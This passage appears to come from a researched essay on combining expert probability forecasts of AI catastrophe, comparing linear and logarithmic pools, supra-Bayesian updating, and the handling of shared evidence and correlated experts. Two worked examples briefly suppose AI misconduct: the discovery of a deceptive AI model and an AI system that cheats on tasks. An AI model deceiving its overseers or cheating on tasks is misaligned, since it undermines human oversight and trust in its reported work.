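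Defenders of the logarithmic pool can account for skill by changing the weights between questions while holding them fixed within each one. In *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) devised an algorithm that learns these weights from a long series of forecasts. Its average expected shortfall against the best fixed weights shrinks towards zero as the series grows. The proof assumes that the experts are calibrated, meaning that events to which they give 10% happen 10% of the time. No such series exists for AI catastrophe, so the weights would have to come from experts' records on other questions.

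### The cost of the logarithmic pool

The result of a logarithmic pool depends on how the organiser divides up the outcomes, such as whether they separate catastrophes caused by people misusing AI from those caused by misaligned AI.

| | Misuse | Misalignment | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| The other expert | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| Linear pool | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Logarithmic pool | 3.1% | 3.1% | 93.75% |

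The logarithmic pool takes the square root of 1 × 9, which is 3, for each of the two kinds of catastrophe and leaves 90 for none. The three values sum to 96, so the pooled probability of catastrophe is 6/96, or 6.25%. If the organiser had asked only about catastrophe in general, both experts would have said 10%, and the pooled probability would also have been 10%. A survey that started listing causes separately could therefore report a fall in risk from 10% to 6.25% even though no expert had changed their mind.

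The linear pool gives 10% either way, because adding up outcomes and averaging experts can be done in either order. Statisticians call this the marginalisation property. According to Pennock and Wellman, Genest also proved that any pool with both marginalisation and unanimity is linear, and that the only pools that also have external Bayesianity are those that copy one fixed expert. So no standard pool is safe against changes in both the order of updating and the list of outcomes.

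Alex Mennen, in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, treats the failure of marginalisation as a decisive objection to the logarithmic pool. In his example, exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. Averaging log odds one outcome at a time gives every outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Rescaling would fix the total, but it would also raise the first outcome's probability to 33.3% merely because the organiser had asked about the other two.

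Jaime Sevilla responds in *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* that the trouble comes from merging outcomes, which is awkward even for a single Bayesian. In an extension of the earlier example, investigators discover a deceptive AI model after both experts have put catastrophe at 10%. Both think this discovery had a 60% chance if a misalignment catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance otherwise. For the expert who mainly fears misalignment, the likelihood ratio for catastrophe as a whole is 5.5, so her 10% becomes 38%. For the one who mainly fears misuse, the ratio is 1.5, so her 10% becomes 14%. They started with the same overall probability and agreed on every likelihood, so the overall probability alone was not enough to determine the update.

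Sevilla's argument explains the discrepancy but does not remove it. In a comment on Sevilla's post, Mennen traced the problem to the experts' different beliefs about what would happen if a given outcome did not occur. Only the detailed calculation, not the simple one, uses these beliefs. The practical lesson for an organiser is to collect separate probabilities for different kinds of catastrophe if future evidence is likely to bear on one kind more than another, and to fix the list of kinds before the first survey.

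The lower figure can also be justified. Neyman and Roughgarden imagine two calibrated experts who consider three outcomes. Each assigns 0.04% to a different outcome and splits the rest equally between the other two. The logarithmic pool assigns 94.6% to the third outcome, which is sensible if each expert found strong evidence that the other lacked. Similarly, if one expert has good grounds for thinking misuse unlikely and the other has good grounds for thinking misalignment unlikely, catastrophe is probably less likely than either believes. But if each expert gave 1% to a danger they had hardly thought about, there is no reason to lower the estimate below 10%.

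The statistician Dennis Lindley questioned the demand for such properties, arguing that a group need not behave like one person. He preferred an approach in which one decision maker treats the experts' opinions as data, and only her own beliefs have to be coherent.

### When experts disagree about the evidence

When experts assign different likelihood ratios to the same evidence, updating each expert's estimate and then taking the logarithmic pool multiplies the pooled odds by the geometric mean of their ratios. If one of the experts at 1% and 30% thinks the ratio is 4 and the other thinks the evidence is irrelevant, the pooled ratio is 2, and the pooled estimate rises from 6.2% to 11.6% whichever expert updates. An equally weighted average becomes 32.1% if the expert at 30% updates, but 16.9% if the expert at 1% does.

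Updating the linear pool as a mixture requires still more information. Suppose the expert at 1% considers the evidence irrelevant, while the expert at 30% considers it 80% likely if catastrophe is coming and 20% likely if not. The updated mixture is 41.7% if the expert at 1% thought the evidence 20% likely either way, but 21.0% if she thought it 80% likely either way, even though her likelihood ratio is 1 in both cases. An organiser who plans to update a mean should therefore ask experts for the two probabilities behind each ratio.

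Many AI surveys report the median. For a yes-or-no event with a shared likelihood ratio, the median comes out the same whether the organiser updates before or after taking it, because updating leaves the experts in the same order. (With an even number of experts, the organiser has to average the middle two in log odds.) Samotsvety's method of dropping the extremes has this property for the same reason. Genest's theorem therefore needs its regularity conditions, since the logarithmic pool is not the only method with this property for a single yes-or-no event. Anyone who thinks that evidence since 2023 has a likelihood ratio of 2, and that the researchers surveyed that year would agree, can move the survey's median from 5% to 9.5% without seeing the individual answers.

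The median is less dependable when experts disagree about the evidence. Take a panel at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%, and give a likelihood ratio of 4 to some members while the rest ignore the news:

| Who updates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.6% | 5% | 5.7% |
| All five | 26.5% | 17.4% | 19.5% |
| Only the two most worried | 22.3% | 5% | 9.5% |
| Only the two least worried | 13.3% | 7.5% | 9.5% |

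When only the two most worried experts revise their estimates, the mean nearly doubles but the median stays the same. Publishing both would show readers that the change came from one end of the panel.

The median estimate of total risk can also differ from the sum of the medians for each danger. If three experts put the risk of catastrophe from misuse at 1%, 9% and 1%, and from misalignment at 9%, 1% and 1%, the median is 1% for each danger, and the two medians sum to 2%. But the experts' totals are 10%, 10% and 2%, so the median total is 10%.

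### The dispute over small risks

The choice of pool matters most when some forecasts are close to zero, as they often are for AI catastrophe. Neyman and Roughgarden give the example of one expert at 0.1% and another at 50%, where the logarithmic pool is about 3% and the linear pool about 25%. They argue that if the experts are calibrated, 0.1% reflects very strong evidence while 50% reflects none in either direction, so the pool should be closer to the more confident forecast.

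Mennen argues that a more extreme forecast doesn't necessarily rest on more evidence. Suppose two experts forecast the next 20 flips of a coin. One gives every possible sequence the same probability, about one in a million. The other gives 10% to one particular sequence. Only the second expert claims to know something remarkable, although her probability for that sequence is far less extreme.

A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* responded with a simulation. In it, the probability supported by the evidence starts at 50% and moves up and down as news arrives, and each expert looks at the evidence once, at a random moment. Experts who look later tend to make more extreme and more accurate forecasts. Averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings, and Mennen accepted this as a compelling case.

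How much an expert has probably learned depends on both their estimate and the probability an uninformed person would start with. If that starting point is 50%, an expert who says 0.1% has probably learned a lot. If it is near zero because global catastrophes are rare, 0.1% may mean only that the expert has not looked into the subject, while the colleague at 30% has moved a long way. A starting point near zero is hard to dismiss for AI catastrophe, which weakens the case for using the geometric mean there.

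The choice of pool also depends on how the forecasts will be scored. Under a logarithmic penalty, a forecaster loses −ln(p), where p is the probability she gave to what happened. Neyman and Roughgarden show that, under this penalty, the logarithmic pool guarantees the largest possible improvement over trusting an expert picked at random. If two experts say 1% and 30%, the pool gives 6.2%, which reduces the expected penalty by about 0.12 whether or not the event happens. The same reasoning favors the linear pool under a squared-error penalty. Changing a forecast from 1% to 0.01% can greatly change the logarithmic penalty but hardly affects squared error.

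A single expert can pull the geometric mean of odds as close to zero as she likes, because it averages log odds, which have no lower limit. If nine experts say 10% and a tenth says 1%, the arithmetic mean is 9.1% and the geometric mean of odds is 8.0%. If the tenth says one in a billion instead, the arithmetic mean falls to 9.0% and the geometric mean to 1.7%. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* that the logarithmic pool gives zero wherever any one expert does. No later evidence could then raise it. The arithmetic mean is more sensitive to a single high estimate. With nine experts at 0.1% and one at 90%, it is 9.1%, almost all of it due to one person, while the geometric mean is 0.25%.

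The choice of pooling method changed the estimate about sixfold in Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Bates asked 42 people for the probabilities of six steps leading to a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, assuming that AGI is built. Bates then generated 5,000 synthetic forecasts, each by picking one respondent's answer at random for every step and multiplying the six together. The geometric mean of odds over these forecasts (logarithmic pooling) was about 1.6%, and the simple mean (linear pooling) was about 9.6%. To calculate the odds, Bates had to change answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, so a respondent who wrote 99.9% counted as more certain than one who wrote 100%.

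The lower figure is hard to defend as a probability. Bates describes the synthetic forecasts as worlds we might be living in, and the chance of an event across possible worlds is the simple mean of its chances in each. If 500 planets each faced a 20% risk and another 500 each faced 0.02%, about 100 would be lost, but applying the geometric mean of 0.7% to all of them would give seven. Bates concedes that one could argue about whether 1.6% is a fair betting price. Randomly mixing different respondents' answers also lowers both means, because people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about others. Keeping each respondent's answers together raises the geometric mean to about 2.3% and the simple mean to about 17.3%.

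The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the geometric mean of odds can lead to bad decisions. Suppose one option is worth 10 for certain, and another is worth 500 with a probability that one expert puts at 10% and another at 0.1%. The arithmetic mean, 5.05%, makes the gamble worth about 25, so it is the better choice. The geometric mean, about 1%, makes it worth about 5, so the certain option is better. If the second expert instead says one in a billion and the prize rises to 500,000, a decision maker using the geometric mean would still refuse the gamble, even though one expert sees a 10% chance of an enormous gain. The same reasoning applies to an enormous loss, and it favours the arithmetic mean when a government must decide how much to spend on prevention and cannot tell which expert to believe.

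Studies of real forecasts have often favoured the logarithmic pool, as Neyman and Roughgarden report. But forecasters can only be scored on questions that have resolved, so no such test covers a disputed 1% risk of global catastrophe over several decades. An organiser who uses the geometric mean for such a risk should at least limit the influence of near-zero answers. Dropping the extremes, as Samotsvety did, achieves this, and the order of updating still doesn't matter. The organiser can instead raise every answer below 1% to 1%, but should do so only once, before any evidence arrives. If the organiser repeats it after each update, an expert who moves from 0.1% to 0.4% will appear not to have moved.

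## Treating expert opinions as data: the supra-Bayesian approach

For a yes-or-no event, neither the linear nor the logarithmic pool can give an answer outside the range of the experts' own estimates, though the right answer sometimes lies there. Suppose two experts and the person consulting them all start at 5%, and each expert then finds separate evidence that raises his estimate to 10%. If the person consulting them trusts both, she should end up above 10%, because each expert has evidence that the other lacks. On the simplest assumptions, her estimate should be 19%.

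She can work this out by treating the experts' opinions as data, which Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, calls the supra-Bayesian procedure. The decision maker may be a real official, or an imaginary person whom the organisers invent for the calculation. Her rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × P(these opinions, if the event will happen) ÷ P(these opinions, if it will not)

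Everything difficult is in the two probabilities on the right, which depend on her model of the experts.

Robert Winkler's *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* (1968) describes the problem of a decision maker who knows little about a quantity, consults several experts, and needs a single distribution for a Bayesian analysis. Morris's *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (1974) presented the first theory of using experts that was wholly consistent with the Bayesian view of probability. In *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), Morris proved that a decision maker who consults one calibrated expert about a continuous quantity should multiply the expert's distribution by her own prior and rescale the product.

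Critics objected that multiplication ignores the information the decision maker and the expert share. If both assign a 5% probability to a yes-or-no event, multiplication gives a posterior of 0.3%, which makes no sense if they have read the same papers. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* (1986) argued that Morris's rule leaves the decision maker no way to express such dependence, and that calibrating the expert properly requires her to assess the likelihoods Morris had hoped to avoid. Dennis Lindley, in *Another Look at an Axiomatic Approach to Expert Resolution* (1986), rejected one of the axioms behind Morris's rule. Lindley's own earlier work had dealt with the likelihoods directly.

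### One expert

Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, worked with log odds. Let x be the log odds that the expert reports. Before hearing him, the decision maker expects x to follow a normal distribution with mean m₁ if the event is coming and a lower mean m₀ if it is not, with the same variance s² in both cases. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then

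[(x − m₀)² − (x − m₁)²] ÷ 2s²

Because the variances are equal, the x² terms cancel and the update is linear in the report:

new log odds = prior log odds + b × (x − c)

Here b is (m₁ − m₀)/s² and c is halfway between m₀ and m₁. A report equal to c leaves her log odds unchanged, and each unit of log odds above or below c shifts them by b. She should adopt the expert's number only if b is 1 and c equals her prior log odds.

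Those conditions can easily fail, even with a good expert. In an example from Lindley and colleagues, the decision maker starts at 50% and b is 1.6. A report of 67% should move her to 75%, and one of 82% should move her to 92%. They also imagine a meteorologist who always gives a 60% chance of rain before wet days and 40% before dry ones. Anyone who knows this can be certain of rain on hearing 60%.

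With AI risk, the more common worry is that experts claim too much. Suppose the decision maker's prior is 5%, and c is also 5% for an expert she would take at face value. An overconfident expert might report log odds twice as far from 5% as his evidence warrants. That doubles the distance between m₀ and m₁ but quadruples the variance, so b falls from 1 to ½. A biased expert might report odds that are always three times too high, which raises c and leaves b at 1.

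| Expert's report | Taken at face value | Overconfident expert | Biased expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 13% | 12.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.03% |

The decision maker shrinks the overconfident expert's reports towards 5%, whether they are above or below it. She shifts all of the biased expert's reports down by the same amount in log odds, so a report of 5% from someone who habitually overstates the risk should lower her own estimate.

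### When an expert changes his mind

Suppose the decision maker and an expert both start at 1%, and she takes his reports at face value. He says 2% in January and 6% in June. The June figure already contains whatever led him to 2%, so she should finish at 6%. The January report has a likelihood ratio of 2.02, and June adds only the change from 2% to 6%, which has a ratio of 3.13.

If she treats the June report as fresh evidence, she compares 6% with the original 1%, gets an odds ratio of 6.32, and multiplies it into odds that already include January's ratio of 2.02. That takes her to 11%. The same mistake can also understate the risk. If everyone had started at 5%, January's 2% would have lowered her estimate, and counting it twice would leave her at 2.4% when the expert was at 6%. In both cases her odds are off by a factor equal to the first report's ratio.

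The change in an expert's estimate is also useful to a decision maker who disagrees with his starting point. Bradley's *Learning from Others* describes an investor who completely trusts an accountant's reading of a company's books, but thinks he knew less about the company beforehand than she did. She wants his judgement of the evidence without his prior. Similarly, if an expert moves from 2% to 6%, his odds rise by a factor of 3.13. A decision maker at 10% can multiply her own odds by that factor and move to 26%, even though the expert's new estimate is below her old one. This is right only if his evidence is new to her. If she had already accounted for the test results that changed his mind, she should stay at 10%.

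A constant bias cancels out, because an expert whose odds are always three times too high still reports the right ratio between his new and old odds. His revisions can therefore be more useful than his estimates. Overconfidence does distort the ratio. If his log odds are always twice as large as they should be, the decision maker should replace the ratio of 3.13 with its square root, 1.77, and move from 10% to 16%.

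Random error is harder to deal with, because people do not report the same number each time they consider the same evidence. In the numerical example from Lindley and colleagues, this error has a standard deviation of 0.5 in log odds. The difference between two reports would then have a standard deviation of about 0.7 from error alone. A move from 2% to 6% is a change of 1.14 in log odds, so much of it could be noise. When reports are this noisy, the earlier report is still useful as a second measurement of the same opinion, and the decision maker should discount the change.

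Double counting has a different effect on dates, where it can create false precision while barely changing the headline year. Suppose a decision maker's distribution for the arrival of AGI has a mean of 2050 and a standard deviation of ten years, and the errors in an expert's reported dates have the same standard deviation. For simplicity, assume both distributions are normal. The expert first says 2045, then changes to 2038. If the decision maker replaces the old report with the new one, her mean is 2044 and her standard deviation is 7.1 years. If she counts both, her mean is still about 2044, but her standard deviation falls to 5.8 years.

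One expert's answers to different questions can also overlap. Suppose an expert gives his probability of AGI by 2040 and then his probability of catastrophe, and the decision maker adopts each in turn. If she adjusts her other beliefs to fit the second answer, her probability of AGI by 2040 will move away from the figure she had just accepted. Bradley shows that she has to satisfy both answers together, and that the two numbers alone don't determine how. Asking the expert for the probability of catastrophe with and without AGI by 2040 would provide the missing information.

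### Several experts

Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, asked how much a decision maker needs to assume before Bayes's rule gives her a usable formula. In one of their cases, she specifies only the average report she expects from each expert and wants a formula that stays consistent however she fills in the rest of her distribution. Her expected posterior must equal her prior, so the formula's average must depend only on the average reports, and only a linear formula has that property. The result is a linear pool that includes her own prior as one of the opinions.

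*An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling* (Romeijn, 2020) explains that if a decision-maker updates by taking a weighted average of her own estimate and one expert's, her prior must equal the report she expects from him on average. If she is at 5%, gives him a weight of 0.2 and hears 30%, she moves to 10%. But she might have expected him to say 20% on average, because he usually sounds alarmed. An ordinary weighted average has no term for that expectation. A linear update with the same slope can include it, and gives 5 + 0.2 × (30 − 20), or 7%.

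Genest and Schervish derived a product rule for experts who are conditionally independent, meaning that once the decision maker knows whether the event will happen, one expert's report tells her nothing about another's. If she takes each expert at face value, and all of them started from the same baseline as she did, the rule for two experts is

posterior odds = (first expert's odds × second expert's odds) ÷ baseline odds

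If two experts each give 10% and the baseline is 5%, the combined odds are (1/9 × 1/9) ÷ 1/19, or 19/81, which is the 19% probability mentioned earlier. The linear rule, with a weight of 0.4 on her own 5% and 0.3 on each expert's 10%, gives 8%. Both results follow correctly from Bayes's rule, under different assumptions about the experts.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson illustrates the point in *Mixing Expert Opinion* (2021) with an urn of 25 white and 25 black marbles, one of which has been secretly marked. An expert sees a jar containing the marked marble and nine others drawn at random, and reports the probability that the marked one is white. If seven of the ten are white, she reports 70%. A second expert then looks at a jar containing the same marked marble, and the decision maker hears both reports. What the decision maker should believe depends on what happened to the other nine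 marbles before the second expert looked.

| What the experts saw | Both say 70% | One says 60%, the other 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Nine newly drawn marbles for the second expert | 84% | 86% |
| About half the evidence in common (approximate) | 77% | 78% |
| One saw twice as many marbles, nobody knows which | 70% | 80% |
| Exactly the same marbles | 70% | cannot happen |

For the second row, Weatherson found that averaging the logarithmic pool and the product rule, weighted by how much of the evidence is independent, comes close to the exact answer. In the third row, one expert saw twenty marbles and the other saw ten of the same marbles, and the first expert's report is rounded so that its exact value provides no clues. The decision maker does best to follow whichever expert is further from the 50% baseline, because that expert has probably seen more evidence.

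Applying that last result to AI risk would be dangerous because it assumes that all the experts reason perfectly from the same prior, so an extreme opinion can come only from strong evidence. Real forecasters can also hold extreme opinions because they are overconfident. Weatherson also assumes that the experts don't know each other's estimates. If they did, they would have to agree under the theory, but AI researchers have known for years what their colleagues think and still disagree by factors of a hundred. Weatherson calls this kind of case the biggest open question for the approach.

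Each additional expert also makes the work much harder, because the number of quantities needed to describe how the experts are related roughly doubles. Jacobs considers correlation among experts the main obstacle to combining their opinions.

### Whose prior?

The choice of baseline can matter more than what the experts report, because a report of 1% is strong evidence of safety only if the expert started well above 1%. If the two experts at 1% and 30% have independent evidence, the product rule gives 30% when they and the decision maker all started at 1%, 7.6% when they all started at 5%, and 0.4% when they all started at 50%.

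When a real decision maker knows the subject, her prior is the natural one to use. When there is no such person, Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, suggest a fairly uninformative prior. For a one-off event, they consider one that treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Its average is 50%, so with a small panel it could pull the estimate of a rare catastrophe well upwards.

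Organisers who don't want to choose a prior for their readers can publish the combined likelihood ratio instead of a posterior. If both experts started at 5%, their reports of 1% and 30% have a joint ratio of about 1.6. A reader who starts at 0.3% would move to 0.5%, and one who starts at 20% would move to 28%. The organisers still have to ask each expert what probability they started from, and a reader who has already used the experts' evidence should not apply the ratio.

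### Opinions about something that has never happened

Applying the rule requires estimating how probable a set of opinions would be if a catastrophe were coming. There are no past cases to base this estimate on, because AI has never killed a tenth of humanity. Bradley objects more broadly that a supra-Bayesian needs a prior over every combination of opinions she might hear, and then over people's opinions about those opinions, so the theory requires "cognitive super-Humans".

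Trust in the expert can partly solve this problem by supplying the missing likelihoods. Weatherson proves that if hearing an expert say 30% would by itself move the decision maker from 5% to 30%, she is already committed to a likelihood ratio of 8.1 for that report, which is his odds divided by her prior odds. She doesn't need to imagine a history of catastrophes to get this ratio, but she has to decide whether he deserves that much trust. She can look for evidence in his answers to related questions that have resolved. If they show that he exaggerates, they may also help her set b and c. Whether someone who is overconfident about next year's benchmarks is equally overconfident about extinction remains a judgement.

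She can also test how much the judgement matters. With a prior of 5% and a report of 30%, a value of ¼ for b gives 8%, ½ gives 13%, 1 gives 30% and 1.6 gives 60%. Even this wide range may be enough for a decision. If a safeguard is worth adopting whenever the risk exceeds 5%, it is worth adopting at every value in the range. If the threshold is 20%, she only needs to decide whether b is above about ¾.

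Hierarchical models estimate some of these quantities from the reports themselves. Wilson and colleagues propose a version for one-off events that groups experts by the reasons they gave. Each expert's probability varies around a group value, and the group values vary around a common value. The decision maker puts priors on the common value and on both amounts of variation, then updates them all together. If five experts from one school of thought say 20% and two from another say 2%, the average is 14.9% when each expert has equal weight and 11% when each group does. The model's weighting is closer to equal weight per group.

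Wilson and colleagues tested their related model for continuous quantities on 45 earlier studies in which experts had answered questions with known answers. It beat individual experts, equal weighting and the classical method, which weights experts by their performance on such questions. In a study of erosion in dams, the average logarithmic score was −0.68 for the model, −1.70 for equal weights and −2.78 for the best of 11 experts, where higher is better. The model's ranges were wider than those of the individual experts, which were too narrow. These results are encouraging for estimates of when AGI will arrive, since a date is a continuous quantity, but they are much weaker support for estimates of catastrophe, where each expert gives a single probability for an event that cannot be repeated.

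The hierarchical model for events also assumes that experts' probabilities centre on the true one. If every expert says 10%, the model's estimate settles near 10% as the panel grows, even if the experts have independent evidence. The model therefore estimates what experts of this kind think, and cannot reach the 19% that independent evidence would justify. This makes it a cautious choice for AI risk, where experts share much of what they know. Few people have used any of these methods in practice, which Wilson and colleagues attribute to the lack of an elicitation procedure built around them.

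### Doing without a single probability

A decision maker who cannot choose a prior can keep a whole set of them and apply Bayes's rule to each. Suppose she regards every probability of catastrophe from 1% to 20% as reasonable, and then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. The low end rises to 3.9% and the high end to 50%, so her range grows from 19 percentage points to 46, although its width in log odds stays the same.

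More evidence of this kind will never bring the two ends of the range closer in log odds. If she also keeps a set of likelihood ratios, from 1 to 4, the range widens in log odds too and runs from 1% to 50%. If she begins by allowing every probability strictly between 0 and 1, she will still allow all of them after any finite amount of evidence.

A set of priors can even widen whatever the evidence turns out to be, which statisticians call dilation. Suppose every prior in her set gives catastrophe a 10% chance, but she doesn't know whether a positive result on a planned test would be reassuring or alarming. Some priors put the chance of a positive result at 80% if catastrophe is coming and 20% if not, and others reverse the two. A positive result moves the first group to 31% and the second to 2.7%, and a negative result does the opposite. Either way, her single figure of 10% becomes a range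 from 2.7% to 31%.

She could narrow the set by discarding priors that gave the evidence a very low probability, but she would have to choose a cut-off. Or she could weight the priors and update the weights, as an organiser does when treating a linear pool as a mixture. The weighted average would then be a single probability again.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a May brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a different way to keep ignorance visible. If you have seen three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank, Lohn defines the Belief in a star as the weight of evidence for it, or 1/6. Its Plausibility is 1 minus the weight of evidence against it, or 4/6. Someone who had to name a probability might say 1/3, since one of the three visible faces has a star. An expert on AI risk would similarly divide 100% among certainty of catastrophe, certainty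 of no catastrophe, and ignorance.

The division can reveal a disagreement that single probabilities hide. In one study, a group of sceptics put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both figures are compatible with the same Belief, 0.05%. In that case, the sceptics would hold far more evidence against catastrophe, and the concerned group would be more ignorant. Nobody asked the two groups about their evidence, so this is only a possibility. Lohn recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome, which would add little work.

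Combining the answers is harder. Lohn takes two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's weight is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will occur, Dempster's rule, a standard formula, gives 4.2%. The product rule gives the same result with a baseline of 50%, but with a baseline of 5% it would give 46%. So when the experts claim no ignorance, the method still contains a prior of 50%, which is strange for AI catastrophe.

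New evidence can take the same form. If the current assessment is 5% for catastrophe, 25% against and 70% ignorance, and an independent finding contributes 20% for, 0% against and 80% ignorance, Dempster's rule raises Belief from 5% to 20% and Plausibility from 75% to 79%, while ignorance falls to 59%. Under this rule, ignorance can never grow, even when the new evidence contradicts the old. Yager's rule, which Lohn also describes, counts conflict between sources as ignorance, so a contradictory finding can leave the assessment less certain than before.

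Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper bounds on a probability, so a reader cannot treat them as the two ends of a set of priors. Lohn also concedes that the different rules can produce strange and conflicting results. An organiser who adopts the scheme should therefore publish the experts' original answers and name the rule before new evidence arrives. The organiser should also keep asking for ordinary probabilities, which can be scored against later events.

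## How shared information among experts distorts an update

The earlier combined estimate of 19%, for two experts who each moved from 5% to 10%, is correct only if their evidence was separate. If the same paper persuaded both of them, the combined estimate should be 10%. Anyone revising a group estimate therefore needs to know how much of the experts' change came from shared information, which several of them used, and how much came from private information, which only one of them has.

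On the log-odds scale, these parts add up. Suppose n experts start from the same prior and interpret the shared evidence in the same way. Then

log odds of expert i = prior + s + uᵢ

where s is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio of the shared evidence, and uᵢ is the same for that expert's private evidence. If the private items are conditionally independent, someone who had seen everything would count each piece once:

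log odds on all the evidence = prior + s + u₁ + … + uₙ

Suppose four experts each start with a 1% probability of an AI catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 99. All four read a public report with a likelihood ratio of 3, and each also has private evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. Each expert's odds become 6 to 99, so each gives an estimate of 5.7%.

| Method | Odds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool | 1/99 × 3 × 2 | 5.7% |
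| Multiply the four experts' updates | 1/99 × 6⁴ | 93% |
| Count the report once and each private item once | 1/99 × 3 × 2⁴ | 33% |

The logarithmic pool, which averages the experts' log odds, produces an estimate that is too low because it gives each private item only a quarter of its proper weight. Multiplying the experts' updates produces one that is far too high because it counts the public report four times. Averaging is right when all the new evidence is shared and multiplying is right when all of it is private, but real panels have a mix of shared and private evidence.

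The experts' answers do not show where between. Here are four ways in which all of them could have arrived at 5.7%:

| Ratio of the shared evidence | Ratio of each expert's private evidence | Estimate on all the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 5.7% |
| 3 | 2 | 33% |
| 2 | 3 | 62% |
| 1 | 6 | 93% |

Zeckhauser (1968), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, described this difficulty for groups whose members share some of their experience but not all of it, when nobody can tell which observations are shared. Clemen (1987), in a paper with the same title, studied a decision maker who believes her experts' opinions are dependent because they share information. The paper covers both quantities with normally distributed errors and yes-or-no observations.

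Suppose two experts have each watched an AI system attempt 20 tasks, and ten of those attempts were the same for both. Each saw the system cheat three times, so both estimate its rate of cheating at 15%. Together they have seen 30 different attempts and between three and six incidents of cheating, depending on how many occurred in the ten attempts they both watched. The combined rate is therefore between 10% and 20%, even though both experts estimated 15%.

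### Shared news and private news

The logarithmic pool can revise by the right amount even when its estimates are wrong. Before the public report appeared, each of the four experts had only private evidence and estimated 2.0%, while their combined evidence supported 14%. The report should triple the odds, which raises the correct estimate from 14% to 33%. The pool's estimate rises from 2.0% to 5.7%, which is too low both before and after the report, but its odds do triple. A decision maker who started at the correct 14% and treated the four experts' revisions as four separate pieces of news would multiply her odds by 81 and finish at 93%.

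If the report instead comes out first and each expert finds private evidence later, the odds should then rise sixteenfold, but the pool's odds only double. An organiser can therefore trust the pooled estimate to move by the right amount after a published evaluation, but it will move too little when experts make separate discoveries.

### Correlated errors and the effective number of experts

For a date or another continuous quantity, the usual way to describe overlap is to say that the experts' errors are correlated. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, built a model of this kind and found the combined distribution quite sensitive to the degree of dependence. In its simplest form, every expert's error has mean zero and variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. A decision maker with no prior information should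 take the plain average of the n answers, and the variance of its error is

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] ÷ n

As n grows, this falls towards rσ² and never goes below it. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, asked how many independent experts would provide the same precision. With equal correlations, the answer is

effective number of experts = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

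| Correlation between errors | 4 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts | No limit on experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

At a correlation of r = 0.3, a hundred experts are worth about 3.3 independent ones, and LEAP's 339 would be worth about the same. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, call it surprising that another correlated expert usually adds very little. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) found the same pattern in professional economic forecasts, whose averages become more accurate as forecasters are added, but with sharply diminishing gains.

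A decision maker who ignores the correlation between experts' errors will be much too confident after updating a timeline. Suppose her distribution for the arrival of AGI has a mean of 2050 and a standard deviation of ten years. A hundred experts, whose errors also have a standard deviation of ten years, give an average date of 2040. If she treats the errors as independent, her mean moves to 2040 and her standard deviation falls to one year. With a correlation of 0.3, her mean should move to 2042 and her standard deviation should fall only to about five years.

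Experts' forecasts are often highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their forecasts. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Such figures should be put into the formula with caution, because they measure the correlation between forecasts rather than between errors. Two excellent forecasters agree mostly because both are right. Nobody can measure the correlation between errors about AI catastrophe, but there are good reasons to expect it to be high. Broomell and Budescu quote Peter Morris's remark that "in most situations most experts have access to the same basic information", and Morris adds that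 experts often have similar training and discuss their views openly.

The effective number applies to probabilities too. Take the normal model of experts' log odds from Lindley and colleagues, and suppose the decision maker would accept any one expert's report at face value. If the reports have correlation r once she knows whether the event will happen, Bayes's rule gives

combined log odds = baseline + effective number × (average log odds − baseline)

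where the baseline is the log odds that she and the experts started from. For the four experts at 5.7%, with a baseline of 1%, a correlation of 1 gives 5.7% and a correlation of zero gives 93%. A correlation of 0.3 gives 30.5%, close to the 33% that came from counting each piece of evidence once.

### Why an expert can deserve a negative weight

Suppose a fifth expert has read the public report and knows nothing else. She estimates 2.9%. Her estimate adds no new evidence, but it shows how much of the other four experts' updates came from the report. The decision maker can multiply the four experts' odds together and divide by the fifth expert's odds three times, which removes the three surplus copies of both the prior and the report. The result is odds of 48 to 99, or a probability of 33%. In log odds, the first four experts each have a weight of 1 and the fifth has a weight of −3.

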